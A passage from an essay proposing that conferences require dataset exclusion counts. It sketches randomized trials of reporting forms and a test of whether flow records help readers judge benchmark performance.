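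A sensible first step would be for a conference to require exclusion counts for new datasets, and for companies or their government customers to require them for test runs. Neither rule would cover everything, but together they would apply to both dataset builders and evaluators.

### What a trial would measure

Reporting checklists have often had disappointing results in tests, so a conference should try the requirement on some submissions before imposing it on all. It could randomly assign papers with new datasets to the current form, the current form plus the one-sentence disclosure, or a form with compulsory counts. Teams that submit several papers should get the same form for all of them, so that they don't copy the counts from one to another.

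The main outcome should be the share of papers in which an independent assessor can follow every item from the candidate pool to the reported score. If the assessor could do this for 15% of papers with the current form and 30% with compulsory counts, the conference would need about 120 papers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It should analyse every submission in its assigned group, including papers that reviewers later reject, because the form could affect which papers get accepted.

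Completed fields may be inaccurate, so auditors should compare the reported numbers with the builders' logs and files for a random sample of papers in each group. The conference should also ask authors how long the form took, to replace the illustrative estimate of ten hours with a measured one. It should count how many authors withdrew their papers or complained that the form exposed sensitive material.

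A second experiment could test whether better reporting helps readers. Researchers could give people the same benchmark paper with or without its flow record and ask them to estimate how a model would perform on the whole candidate pool. They could check the estimates by running the model on the removed items as well. They could also include some benchmarks with complete records but many wrong answer keys, to see whether a tidy diagram makes readers trust these flawed benchmarks more.
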